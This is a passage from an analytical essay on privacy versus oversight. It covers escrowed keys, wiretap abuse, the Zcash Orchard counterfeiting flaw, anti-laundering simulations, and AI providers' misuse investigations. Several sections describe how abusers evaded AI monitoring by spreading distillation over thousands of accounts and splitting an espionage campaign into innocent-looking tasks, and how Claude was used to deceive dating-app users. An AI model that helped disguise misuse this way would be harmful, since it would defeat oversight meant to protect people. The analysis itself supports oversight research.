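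All three objections apply to Starknet's pool. The encrypted viewing keys are on a public ledger, where anyone can copy them. A thief with the master key could open the whole history of every user registered under it without breaking into anything else, and a new master key wouldn't protect the copies already made. Ethereum IPTF gives a high rating to the risk that someone will store encrypted viewing keys and records now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. The malformed key that could have frozen withdrawals is an example of the second objection. As for the third, Starknet hopes that every application built on STRK20 will use FPI for screening and disclosure.

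The Clipper chip's technical failure is weaker evidence against current designs. Starknet and AuditPay use zero-knowledge proofs to make sure the escrow works, which the Clipper chip couldn't do. But Blaze's discovery wasn't the only reason the chip failed, and better proofs don't make people more willing to trust whoever holds the key. Abelson and colleagues wrote mainly about communications, whereas governments have had access to bank records for decades. Someone who now pays by bank transfer would reveal less to the authorities by switching to a pool with escrow, as long as nobody stole the master key.

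### Intruders and insiders

Telephone networks provide better evidence of what can go wrong, because they have long had built-in access. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to make their networks capable of wiretapping. In 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that November that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

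A list of wiretaps is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it may show which of its spies have been discovered. The Salt Typhoon break-ins show that companies may fail to protect the secrets in their wiretapping systems. But defenders of escrow can fairly point out that the hackers exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and that no public evidence proves they got in through the wiretapping systems.

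An earlier case in Greece is clearer. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's exchanges to listen in on about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Without these functions, the intruders would have had to build their own.

Authorised staff can also misuse access. According to a court opinion released in May 2023, the FBI improperly searched a database of foreign intelligence more than 278,000 times. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Stronger protection against outsiders would not have prevented these searches, because the people who ran them had permission to use the database.

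Appointing someone to oversee a flow of information creates another party that could misuse it, and that party knows even more than those it oversees. Someone then has to oversee the overseer, which Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

Bluemke and colleagues think that technology can break this chain. An auditor could run an agreed test, such as a search for signs of fraud, on encrypted records and learn only the result and proof that the test ran correctly. Several parties could jointly control which tests the auditor may run. This would suit a search for a known pattern, but an investigator who finds something strange usually wants to look at the records themselves.

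AuditPay's limit of 100 addresses a day is a cruder remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. An auditor could fill at most 36,500 places on the watchlist in a year. The limit wouldn't stop an auditor from watching a politician, but it would rule out searches on the scale of the FBI's.

### Public accounts of secret orders

Investigators have reason to keep surveillance orders secret, because a suspect who learns of one may destroy evidence. But secrecy also keeps the public from knowing whether the authorities follow their own rules. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and four co-authors, one of whom had also worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, proposed a way to show whether the authorities follow the rules while keeping the orders secret.

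When a judge signs a sealed order, the court publishes a commitment to it on a permanent public ledger. The investigating agency does the same for its demand to a company, and the company does the same for its response. Zero-knowledge proofs can then show, without identifying anyone, that the three documents are consistent, for instance that the agency didn't demand more accounts than the judge allowed. The courts can also publish totals, using a technique that lets judges add up their figures without showing them to each other. Once an order is unsealed, anyone can check it against the original commitment.

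If FPI had to publish such commitments, users could see how many accounts it had opened and for what kinds of authority, and ask questions if the number rose from ten a month to a thousand. Starknet's announcement describes FPI's legal review but doesn't mention a public count of requests. IPTF's procedure comes closer because it puts a hash of every disclosure on a public register.

A ledger can't reveal an order that nobody enters in it. The company that receives a demand can refuse to comply unless the ledger contains a matching commitment, but this works only if the company is willing to refuse. A ledger also can't show whether a judge was right to approve an order, so somebody has to read the order to judge that.

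### Mathematical limits and human ones

Each of these safeguards combines a rule that cryptography or hardware can enforce with a judgement that it can't.

| Safeguard | What the technology enforces | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starknet's proof at registration | The auditor can open every user's viewing key | Open keys only for lawful requests |
| Starknet's scoped disclosure | The enclave can release one transfer and keep the rest hidden | Decide how much a request should cover |
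| AuditPay's watchlist | The auditor can't watch more than a fixed number of addresses | Set the number and choose the targets |
| Threshold custody | Too few holders can't decrypt anything | Choose independent holders, who refuse improper requests |
| An allowance for each payer | Payments above the allowance aren't anonymous | Give each operator only one allowance |
| Public commitments to secret orders | Nobody can change an order without detection | Publish every order and judge whether it was justified |

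The enclave's protection is weaker than the others in that middle column, because it depends on hardware that researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack. People can also change the code that applies the mathematics. On Starknet, seven of the Security Council's twelve members must sign any change to the disclosure rules. OpenZeppelin found in its review that whoever governs the contract could replace it without delay, so users who disliked a new rule would have no time to withdraw their money before it took effect.

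## Whether totals can be checked when no transaction can be traced

An auditor who holds an escrowed key and doubts a total can open the records behind it. Without such a key, or users willing to hand over theirs, the auditor has to trust the system's proofs that the hidden amounts add up. In 2026 a researcher found a four-year-old flaw in the proofs behind Orchard, then the main shielded pool of the private currency Zcash. The flaw could have let someone forge coins. Zcash's developers had to work out what they could still establish about the total number of coins when nobody could inspect individual ones.

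### A missing constraint

*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes the discovery. Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds work on Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April to find flaws before criminals did. On 29 May, Hornby used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, released the day before, to review Orchard's proof circuit and found that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins without detection. The flaw had existed since Orchard launched in May 2022.

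A proof circuit is the set of equations, called constraints, that a hidden transaction has to satisfy. The network can't read the amounts, so it accepts any transaction with a valid proof that the equations hold. If the designers forget a constraint, someone may be able to make a valid proof of a false statement.

For example, suppose a circuit required only that the notes going into a transaction have the same total value as the notes coming out. The owner of a $9,000 note could split it into a note for $20,000 and another for minus $11,000, spend the first and throw away the second. The circuit also needs a constraint that no note is negative. Orchard's circuit lacked a different constraint, but the network could likewise accept a transaction that created money. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

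The repair took five days. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports that Hornby told engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) on the evening of the discovery, and that they began coordinating privately with miners and exchanges on 31 May. An emergency update disabled Orchard transactions on 2 June, and a second update restored them the next day with a corrected circuit. Some critics complained that a small group could arrange all this privately, although announcing the flaw before fixing it would have alerted potential thieves.

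The fix prevented new forgeries but couldn't show whether any had already been made. The price of ZEC, Zcash's coin, fell by more than half after the disclosure, even though nobody had found a counterfeit.

### The turnstile

Zcash already had a way to check Orchard from the outside. New coins start at public addresses. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that the blockchain shows the amount whenever value moves between pools, but not who sent or received it. Anyone can therefore calculate a pool's public balance by subtracting what has left from what has entered, without information about any account inside.

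The turnstile is a rule that no more value may leave a shielded pool than the public record shows entering it. According to Zcash's documentation, every computer that checks the blockchain must reject a block of transactions that would make a pool's balance negative. Zcash adopted this indirect method because privacy makes "direct auditing of the total monetary supply" impossible, as its *Sprout-to-Sapling Migration* states.

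Suppose 1,000 coins have entered a pool, and a forger creates another 200 inside it. The notes in the pool are now nominally worth 1,200 coins. The public balance is still 1,000, because it counts only coins entering and leaving the pool, so it won't reveal the forgery until people try to withdraw more than 1,000.

| What happens | Public balance | Coins claimed inside the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users deposit 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
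| A forger creates 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| The forger withdraws 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Honest users withdraw 800 | 0 | 200 |
| The last honest users try to withdraw 200 | 0 (the network refuses) | 200 |

The turnstile worked, since only 1,000 coins got out, but the 200 it stopped belonged to honest users. The network can't distinguish a forged note from a genuine one, so it pays whoever comes first. If the forger had waited until everyone else had left, the loss would have fallen on the forger.

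The refusal in the last row proves that the pool contained too many coins, but not who forged them or when. The forger may have left years earlier. An investigator who started with the people whose withdrawals failed would be questioning the victims.

The forgery might also have gone undetected. If the owners of 200 genuine coins had lost their keys, they could never have tried to withdraw. The forger's 200 coins and the other users' 800 would then have emptied the pool exactly, with no refused withdrawal to reveal the forgery.

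### The search for counterfeits

Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the Orchard flaw. Some of the world's best cryptographers had examined the circuit for years without noticing it, Hornby had the latest AI tools and was looking for this kind of mistake, and the developers closed the gap quickly. These are good reasons to think that few people could have found the flaw, but someone could still have found it and kept quiet. Wilcox and colleagues also say that users shouldn't have to rely on anyone's assessment.

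According to The Defiant, the Zcash Foundation, which builds software for running the network, said the turnstile had confirmed that the total supply was intact. Wilcox and colleagues, however, said that cryptography alone could not show whether someone had forged coins. The two statements are compatible because they concern different totals. The Foundation meant the public balances, which the turnstile keeps within the number of coins issued, while Wilcox and colleagues meant the coins claimed inside Orchard, which nobody can count.

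*A Bug Could Have Printed Unlimited Zcash For Four Years. Did Anyone?* (2026), by the blockchain-data company Bitquery, looks for indirect evidence of counterfeiting in the public flows. Bitquery found that the number of coins, about 16.75 million, matched the issuing schedule, and that the shielded pools held close to a record amount. It found no unusual withdrawals between the release of Opus 4.8 on 28 May and the suspension of Orchard on 2 June. Orchard gained about 11,000 ZEC over those days.

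The match with the schedule is weaker evidence than it sounds. When coins leave Orchard, the public record subtracts them from Orchard's balance and adds them to another balance, so the total still matches the schedule whether the coins are genuine or forged. The quiet days at the end of May count only against a thief who needed Opus 4.8 to find the flaw, because a thief who found it without help in 2023 would have had three years to use it.

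The size of the pools is better evidence, because a very large theft would have drained Orchard noticeably, though smaller ones are harder to exclude. Bitquery puts normal daily variation at around 25,000 ZEC, with some days reaching 200,000, and accepts that a patient thief could have taken out 50,000 to 100,000 ZEC without being noticed. That would have been worth $24 million to $48 million at the late July price of about $475. Forged coins that never left the pool would not have affected the flows.

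Totals are hard to check when a blockchain hides the amounts of its transactions. In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded that there was no way to know whether anyone had used the flaw in Zcash to steal. He called this kind of fragility the fundamental problem with blockchains, but that goes too far, since anyone can add up the coins on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's.

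### Ironwood

Zcash's developers responded with an upgrade called Ironwood, which created a new shielded pool of the same name. The upgrade took effect on schedule on 28 July 2026, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

In the design documented by the Zcash Protocol Developers (2026), Ironwood has its own public balance and its own records of notes and nullifiers, so nothing in Orchard counts as money in Ironwood until it is moved there. No new value may enter Orchard. People with notes there can withdraw them or split them into smaller notes of their own, but according to The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation*, they can no longer pay anyone else inside the pool.

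The ban on payments inside Orchard closes a gap in the turnstile. Before the upgrade, a forger could profit without withdrawing anything by buying something from another Orchard user, who couldn't tell that the coins were counterfeit and could spend them in turn. Now an Orchard coin has to leave the pool before anyone else can receive it, and the turnstile limits how many can leave.

Zcash's Ironwood upgrade capped the number of usable coins from its first day, before most people had moved their money. In MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, Wilcox says that anyone who runs the full Zcash software can verify the supply independently, and that proving whether counterfeiting had ever happened wasn't the upgrade's main purpose. This is a more modest claim than in the June post, where Wilcox and colleagues hoped to "prove the non-existence of counterfeit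 Zcash in the Orchard pool". The modest claim is the accurate one, though it assumes that the pools where people still pay each other have no similar flaw.

### What the migration shows

Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC, worth roughly $1.7 billion, when the upgrade took effect, according to Galaxy Research, part of the crypto company Galaxy Digital. A tracker showed 40,207 ZEC in the new pool, Ironwood, on the first day. By 30 July, Ironwood held between 410,000 and 413,000 ZEC, and about 3.29 million remained in Orchard.

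These figures provide very little evidence about forgery. The turnstile will let the first 3.66 million coins out of Orchard whether or not they are genuine, so withdrawals of a few hundred thousand would succeed either way. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* notes that the tracker measures how many people have adopted the new pool, not whether the supply is correct.

If Orchard eventually emptied without an attempt to withdraw too much, this would not prove that nobody had used the flaw, although Galaxy Research argues that it would. Forged coins could have left in place of lost ones, as in the example with 200 of each. Orchard will probably never empty anyway. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* says there is no deadline for moving, and some people have lost their keys. Two older Zcash pools, Sprout and Sapling, still contain money years after newer ones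 replaced them.

A failed withdrawal would therefore be proof of an excess, but a long run of successful ones can't prove that there was none.

ZODL also says that genuine coins will move to Ironwood and leave any fake ones stranded, but this is true only if the genuine coins move first. A reader who replied to Wilcox and colleagues pointed out that a quick forger could get fake coins into the new pool before then. Galaxy Research likewise expects whoever leaves the old pool last to bear any shortfall.

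This gives honest users a reason to hurry, but they lose some privacy if they do. The first people to arrive in Ironwood have a smaller anonymity set than they had in Orchard. The amount each of them moves is also public, so someone who transfers an unusual sum all at once may be easier to recognise. Sean Bowe, a Zcash developer, called the ability to split notes a privacy safeguard, presumably because people can move their money in less distinctive amounts.

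### When a proof is wrong

A business can often find an error in its books by comparing them with a separate record, such as a bank statement or receipts. An error in a proof circuit is harder to notice, because a false proof that the circuit allows looks the same as a true one. Computers around the world checked every Orchard transaction for four years, and any forged ones would have passed without any sign of a problem.

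Other designs that rely on zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness. If the circuit had a similar mistake, an operator that had spent $450,000 might prove that it had spent less than $10,000, or a thief might pass the screening in Privacy Pools with stolen coins. An auditor who kept only the proofs could check them all again and get the same wrong answers.

Zcash's developers had a second source of evidence because the amounts that cross between pools are public. The turnstile therefore works even if the proofs inside Orchard are worthless. If Zcash had hidden those amounts too and relied on another proof to enforce the balance, a flaw in that proof could have let forged coins leave the pool unnoticed.

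Escrow could allow a more thorough check. On Starknet, whoever holds the auditor's key could in principle add up all the unspent notes and compare the total with what the pool holds. This would expose an excess without waiting for the last users to leave, and might show who had it. But the auditor would have to open everyone's records, and a flaw that let someone forge coins might also let them falsify the encrypted copies.

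The other remedy is to make such flaws less likely. Ironwood's developers, like StarkWare, used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries only some cases, a formal proof covers all of them, and it would fail if a constraint it needed were missing.

Bowe said that the work had removed "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from Ironwood. zkSecurity, a firm that built an initial formal verification of the whole Orchard circuit, was more cautious. It had a week for its review, concentrated on the riskiest parts, and warned that finding no problem in an area didn't guarantee that there was none. A formal proof also can't correct a mistaken specification. If a spending rule mistakenly omitted refunds, for example, a computer could still confirm that the circuit followed the rule as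 written.

Formal verification is still a large improvement over having experts read the circuit, which failed to reveal Orchard's flaw for four years. It's also more urgent now that a thief could also use a strong AI model to search for such flaws.

### Coins and actions

The turnstile works because every genuine coin that leaves a pool must have entered it, so the number that entered limits the number that can leave. Some of what agents do is limited in the same way. In Crapis and Buterin's scheme, a customer can't buy more service than the deposit and refunds will cover. If an issuer has signed 1,000 tokens and websites have accepted 1,200 different ones, somebody has forged at least 200, although nobody can tell from the count who did it.

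The operator in the licence example, however, has not forged any money. It put $450,000 of real money into the system and spent the same amount. If all of it passed through one shielded pool, the turnstile would show no excess, and the supplier's withdrawals would look proper. The pool's public balance combines everybody's money, so it can't be used to check the $10,000 rule, which applies to each operator separately.

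Money is also the easy case, because most of what agents do doesn't involve a conserved quantity. The agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal copied data and left the originals in place, so no balance went down. A biased hiring agent can reject 500 applicants without using up anything an overseer could have counted beforehand. An AI company can compile statistical summaries of what its agents do, but if it reports 1,000 break-in attempts when there were 1,200, there is no record of inflows, as there would be with money, to expose the missing 200.

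Anonymous credentials partly solve this problem, because a website that requires one token per request makes requests a little like coins. But this limits requests only at websites that ask for tokens, and it treats all requests alike. An agent could spend one token to look at a pizza menu and another to try a stolen password, and the website would correctly count two tokens without distinguishing between the two uses.

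## How much misuse shows only when transactions are linked

A website that counts anonymous tokens can't tell whether the same agent spent any two of them. How much this matters depends on how much misuse an overseer can recognise only by connecting actions. The best evidence comes from experiments with simulated bank payments and from AI companies' investigations of their own customers. Neither tested unlinkable transactions directly, but they give a fair idea of what an overseer would miss if transactions couldn't be linked.

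### Laundering across 29 institutions

A bank sees only its own customers' payments, so if a launderer moves money through six banks, each bank sees only a small part of the route. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) tested how much a wider view would help. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is a bank for central banks.) Real payment records from many banks are hard to get, so the project simulated two months of transactions among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then added two kinds of money laundering, layering and smurfing. In layering, money spreads through several tiers of accounts and comes together again at the end. Smurfing is a form of structuring.

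The researchers compared three views of the same payments: each institution examining only its own transactions, one system examining all the transactions in a country, and one system examining those in all six countries. They tested a set of fixed rules, like those many banks use, and four machine-learning models. The most successful model, a graph neural network, treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, so it can learn the shape of a laundering scheme.

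When institutions worked alone, the fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and machine-learning models found more than twice as many. With a cross-border view, the graph neural network found about 80%. Machine learning at separate institutions also produced about 40% fewer false alarms than fixed rules did there, and a national view increased that reduction to about 75%.

The project's headline result, a threefold improvement in detection, therefore combines the effects of better models and a wider view. Detection rose from 25% to 80%, and better models account for at least 25 of those 55 percentage points, which leaves at most 30 for the wider view.

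The researchers then repeated the test with privacy protections. They first tried to encrypt everything homomorphically, but the encrypted data were too large to handle, even on computers with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. So they encrypted personal details, including account numbers, and added random noise to the payment flows. The cross-border system still found about 75% of the launderers, which suggests that these protections reduced detection very little.

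In another arrangement, institutions shared what their models had learned but not their payment data. They found just under 70% of the launderers but often missed the connections between them. This arrangement cut false alarms by 40%, compared with 80% for the cross-border system.

### Payments without names

In June 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England published a second experiment, which tested what the operator of a system that carries payments between banks could detect with very little information. The Hub's *Project Hertha* summarises the experiment. Its full report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, describes a simulated year of British consumer payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types.

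The banks knew everything about their own customers, including payments by other methods. The system's operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and pseudonyms for the sender and receiver. Each party flagged the 1% of accounts that looked most suspicious. The researchers trained the models on seven of the ten types of scheme and held out the other three to serve as new schemes.

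| Who looked for illicit accounts | Known schemes found | New schemes found | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| The payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks that also used the system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

Overall, working together raised the share of illicit accounts detected by about five percentage points, which the BIS Innovation Hub reports as a 12% improvement. The gain was larger for new schemes, and detection became twice as accurate for some schemes that involved many accounts at different banks. The operator did worse when a scheme used few accounts and mixed in cash.

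The second row is the most interesting for a debate about privacy because the operator, with no names and only a few facts about each payment, found nearly as many illicit accounts as the banks did. A lasting pseudonym seems to provide most of the information needed to notice suspicious behaviour. Someone needs the name later, to investigate the account or close it.

### The link that both experiments kept

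In Hertha, a view of the whole network added only five points to what institutions achieved separately, but even a bank working alone could see all of an account's payments in order. The narrowest view in either experiment contained far more links than a supplier would have in Crapis and Buterin's scheme, so the small gain offers little reassurance about unlinkable payments.

Hertha's schemes involved warning signs such as an abrupt change in an account's behaviour, money that leaves soon after it arrives, and repeated dealings with the same people. None of these can appear in a single payment. Aurora's encryption hid who owned an account but still let the system follow the account across payments, and the BIS Innovation Hub accepts that such data might count as pseudonymous rather than anonymous.

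The experiments measured the value of combining different institutions' records when each account's payments were already linked. They didn't measure how much further detection would decline without those links. The decline would probably be much larger, because the models would have no accounts to assess.

Links also help in training models. Hertha's best models were trained on past cases that the researchers had labelled as illicit. Models without such examples found only 6% of illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. The payment system's model, which was trained on them, found 39% of illicit accounts. In a real system the examples would come from investigations. If a bank confirms that an account belonged to a launderer, a model can be trained on all the account's earlier payments, but if the payments are unlinkable, it can be trained only on the payment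 that exposed the launderer.

All these figures come from simulations in which researchers inserted laundering patterns defined by experts. Real launderers may behave differently, and the BIS Innovation Hub called for long trials with real payments alongside existing methods. The Hub says it will release more details about Aurora's second phase as the work continues.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

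AI companies have an advantage over payment systems because they can read what their customers ask for. They still report that a lot of abuse looks harmless when each request is viewed on its own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used its model, Claude, to improve their own. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbade this use. The companies collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

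A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many real analysts might also ask. The pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Anthropic connected the accounts through coordinated timing, shared payment methods, network addresses and other technical details of the requests. In DeepSeek's case, it traced some accounts to individual researchers.

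The campaigns grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 36 an hour per account, so a limit of 100 requests an hour, like the one in Cloudflare's example, might not have revealed anything unusual.

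The same report describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". An overseer who read even a hundred conversations might have seen only a chatbot playing a character. To recognise the fraud, the overseer would have had to connect the conversations with the apps and what the apps told their users.

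### Small tasks and grey areas

Agents can spread an operation over many steps as well as many accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic believes they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, through tasks that looked innocent because Claude never received the full context.

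Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. If it hadn't been able to link the requests, it might not have been able to act on any after the first suspicious one.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that many requests from malicious users fall into a "gray zone". Someone who asks a model to translate a text, change some code or build a website might be a criminal, but is much more likely to be an ordinary customer. OpenAI therefore studies patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", partly to avoid disrupting honest users' work. In one case, many Korean-language accounts were active during the same narrow periods, and each was used for a different technical problem. Together, the problems suggested that the accounts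 were being used to develop malware.

Some useful links lie outside the AI company's records. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that produced political comments and cartoons. OpenAI found the same material on the social network X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. An investigator might see nothing wrong with short comments about electricity prices until learning that supposedly unconnected Americans all posted them for one Chinese company.

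OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users seldom keep to one platform and may use several AI models, so even a company that links everything its customers do will miss some of the misuse. For example, OpenAI needed Anthropic's published findings to connect one operation to another that it had stopped a year earlier.

### What would have been visible without accounts

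In the distillation campaigns, the abusers had already split their activity across thousands of accounts, so the accounts alone did not show who was behind them. Anthropic linked the accounts using payment details, network addresses and other traces. Anonymous payments and network privacy would remove much of this evidence, though a provider could still read the prompts.

If the 16 million exchanges had arrived through Crapis and Buterin's scheme, Anthropic would probably still have noticed tens of thousands of similar prompts. But it couldn't have told whether they came from one AI company or from thousands of analysts who had copied a popular template, and it would have had no accounts to ban. It could have refused all such prompts or burned the stake behind each one, but either would also have punished any honest analysts who used the template.

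The strongest argument in the AI companies' reports for linking transactions is that, without links, a provider has to judge each request by its content. When the content is ambiguous, the provider must either let abuse through or refuse honest customers.

The reports are biased, though, because they describe successful investigations by companies that had linked records and used them, so we can't tell from them how much the same investigators would have found without the links. Anthropic also says that its cases are notable examples, not typical misuse, and it has a commercial interest in the subject, since distillation helps its competitors.

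### Clio's summaries

Anthropic has also shown that an overseer can learn a lot without reading individual conversations. In December 2024 it described Clio, a system that uses Claude to summarise how people use Claude.

Clio first has Claude write a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups the summaries by meaning, and Claude gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups into broader categories. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see what share of conversations concerned job applications without seeing anyone's application.

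Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam meant to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts as a group did, and Anthropic removed them.

That last step required links, which Anthropic already has because it holds the conversations and knows which account each came from before Clio begins. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, a few authorised employees can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved. Clio limits what most analysts see, but the company can still identify customers.

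Clio's privacy protection also depends on linking conversations from the same person. A minimum number of people per group protects individuals only if Anthropic can count people. If conversations were unlinkable, one patient who discussed a rare illness in 500 conversations might look like 500 patients, and Clio could publish a description of that one person's life as if it described a group.

Anthropic has since used a related method to monitor agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Claude summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so a human reviewer can notice activity such as click farming, which looks harmless one click at a time. The reviewer reads much less, but the system still needs the original records.

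In 2025, Google researchers described a system that further limits who can see users' records. A phone encrypts its data and releases it only to approved software in a secure enclave, where an AI model sorts it into categories. Only totals, with random noise added, leave the enclave. Each user's records are readable on the phone and briefly inside the enclave, but Google's analysts never see them.

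### Differential privacy

Those noisy totals rely on differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee where Clio relies on Claude's judgement. The guarantee is that one person's data hardly affects what anyone can learn from the published result. For any two collections of data that differ only in one person's records, and any set of possible results S,

P(the first collection gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the second collection gives a result in S)

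The number ε (epsilon) controls the amount of privacy. The smaller it is, the less one person's data can affect the result, and the more noise has to be added to it.

Surveys on embarrassing subjects have long used a simple version. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 operators whether they spent more than $10,000 last week. Each operator secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the operator flips again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

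If 100 operators spent more than $10,000, about 50 of them will get heads and truthfully say yes. About 500 operators will answer at random, which adds about 250 yeses. A researcher who receives 300 yeses can subtract 250 and double the remainder to get 100. The estimate will typically be wrong by 20 or 30, but the researcher will have a reasonable idea of how common large spending is.

The researcher still can't identify the large spenders. An operator that exceeded $10,000 says yes 75% of the time, and one that didn't says yes 25% of the time. The first figure is three times the second, so e^ε is 3. Only the operator needs to link its payments, but it has to add them up and report honestly, and an operator with something to hide could lie.

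More often, one organisation holds everyone's records, works out an exact total and adds noise before publishing it. This removes the need to trust each operator's answer, but the organisation then holds the linked records. It needs the links because the right amount of noise depends on how much one party could change the total.

Suppose ε is 0.1 for each party in the licence example, where the operator has 50 instances. If the organisation treats the operator as one party, the operator's presence can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If it treats the instances as 50 separate parties, their combined presence can multiply that probability by as much as e^5, or about 148, so the operator would have very little of the promised privacy.

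With this value of ε, a typical count would be wrong by about 10. An overseer could easily see the number of operators above $10,000 rise from 40 to 400, but not from zero to one. Better engineering couldn't remove this limit, because differential privacy is meant to prevent anyone from detecting a single party, which is often what an investigator is looking for.

### Audits with restricted data

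Whether noisy totals are enough depends on the auditor's question. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) found this in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* by simulating audits of decision-making algorithms. An auditor in such a simulation might ask whether software that advises on parole favours white defendants. They varied how detailed and complete the auditor's data were and compared the conclusions.

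Totals protected by differential privacy let auditors measure several kinds of unfairness accurately while protecting individuals, and the organisation didn't have to reveal much about its system. But the auditors couldn't investigate why a disparity existed, and they couldn't easily look at groups that nobody had included in the totals.

Two other protections were less successful. Auditors who received records with some information removed could miss serious disparities or get misleading results. Synthetic records, which imitate real ones, tended to make disparities look smaller than they were. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing statistics as a minimum, and also letting approved auditors analyse complete, real records in secure systems.

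The biased hiring agent fits this research well. If companies published noisy totals of how many applicants from each group their agents rejected, an auditor could detect the bias without identifying any applicant. The employer would still need records that link each decision to the applicant's group. The auditor would probably also need to see those records to discover that an agent was penalising people who had taken time off to raise children.

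Zaccour and colleagues studied algorithms that make one kind of decision repeatedly, which are easier to audit than an agent that might do anything. Their finding about synthetic data is also a reason for some caution about Aurora and Hertha. The payment researchers deliberately added laundering to their simulations, so it could not be missing, but the simulations might lack subtler patterns found in real payments.

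### Populations and histories

When transactions cannot be linked, an overseer may still see patterns that exist across a population, but not those that exist only in the history of one agent or operator.

| What an overseer might look for | What has to stay connected | Can it survive unlinkability? |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden rise in questions about one chemical | Nothing, if the provider can read the prompts | Yes |
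| Thousands of similar prompts | Nothing, if the provider can read the prompts | Yes, but not the number of customers behind them |
| Bias in hiring decisions | Each decision, the applicant's group and the agent used | Yes, if the employer records all three |
| Innocent-looking steps in one attack | The steps that one customer took | Only if the steps share a session and the system links sessions |
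| A gradual change in one agent's behaviour | That agent's actions over time | No |
| An operator's spending of $450,000 in a week | All of the operator's payments | No |

The distillation campaigns belong in both groups. The repeated prompts were a pattern in the population, but the evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba was responsible came from the histories of particular accounts. Detecting the espionage campaign depended much more on history, because each task on its own could have come from an honest security tester.

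Even Anthropic's general research on misuse starts with account histories. When Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it first summarized what each account had done, then identified 13,873 separate actions from those summaries. If the actions had not been linked to accounts, Anthropic could have seen which techniques were common, but not which ones the same attacker had combined.

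Transactions can be linked into a history without names. Hertha's payment system used pseudonyms, and an anonymous credential can keep a running total in a hidden counter, though only of what its designers chose to count.

### The cost to people who did nothing wrong

Large searches of linked records still affect many innocent people. In Hertha's simulation, about 1% of accounts were illicit and each party flagged 1% of accounts. Roughly half of the flagged accounts were probably innocent, even when the banks and the payment system worked together. In a country with 50 million accounts, the same rate would flag about 250,000 innocent accounts.

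An overseer can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer accounts, but will then miss more of the misuse. When Hertha's payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, just 5% of them were innocent. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of all the illicit ones, 73% of those flagged were innocent. That is still a lower share of false alerts than in many existing bank systems, where as many as 95% may be false, according to research that the BIS Innovation Hub cites.

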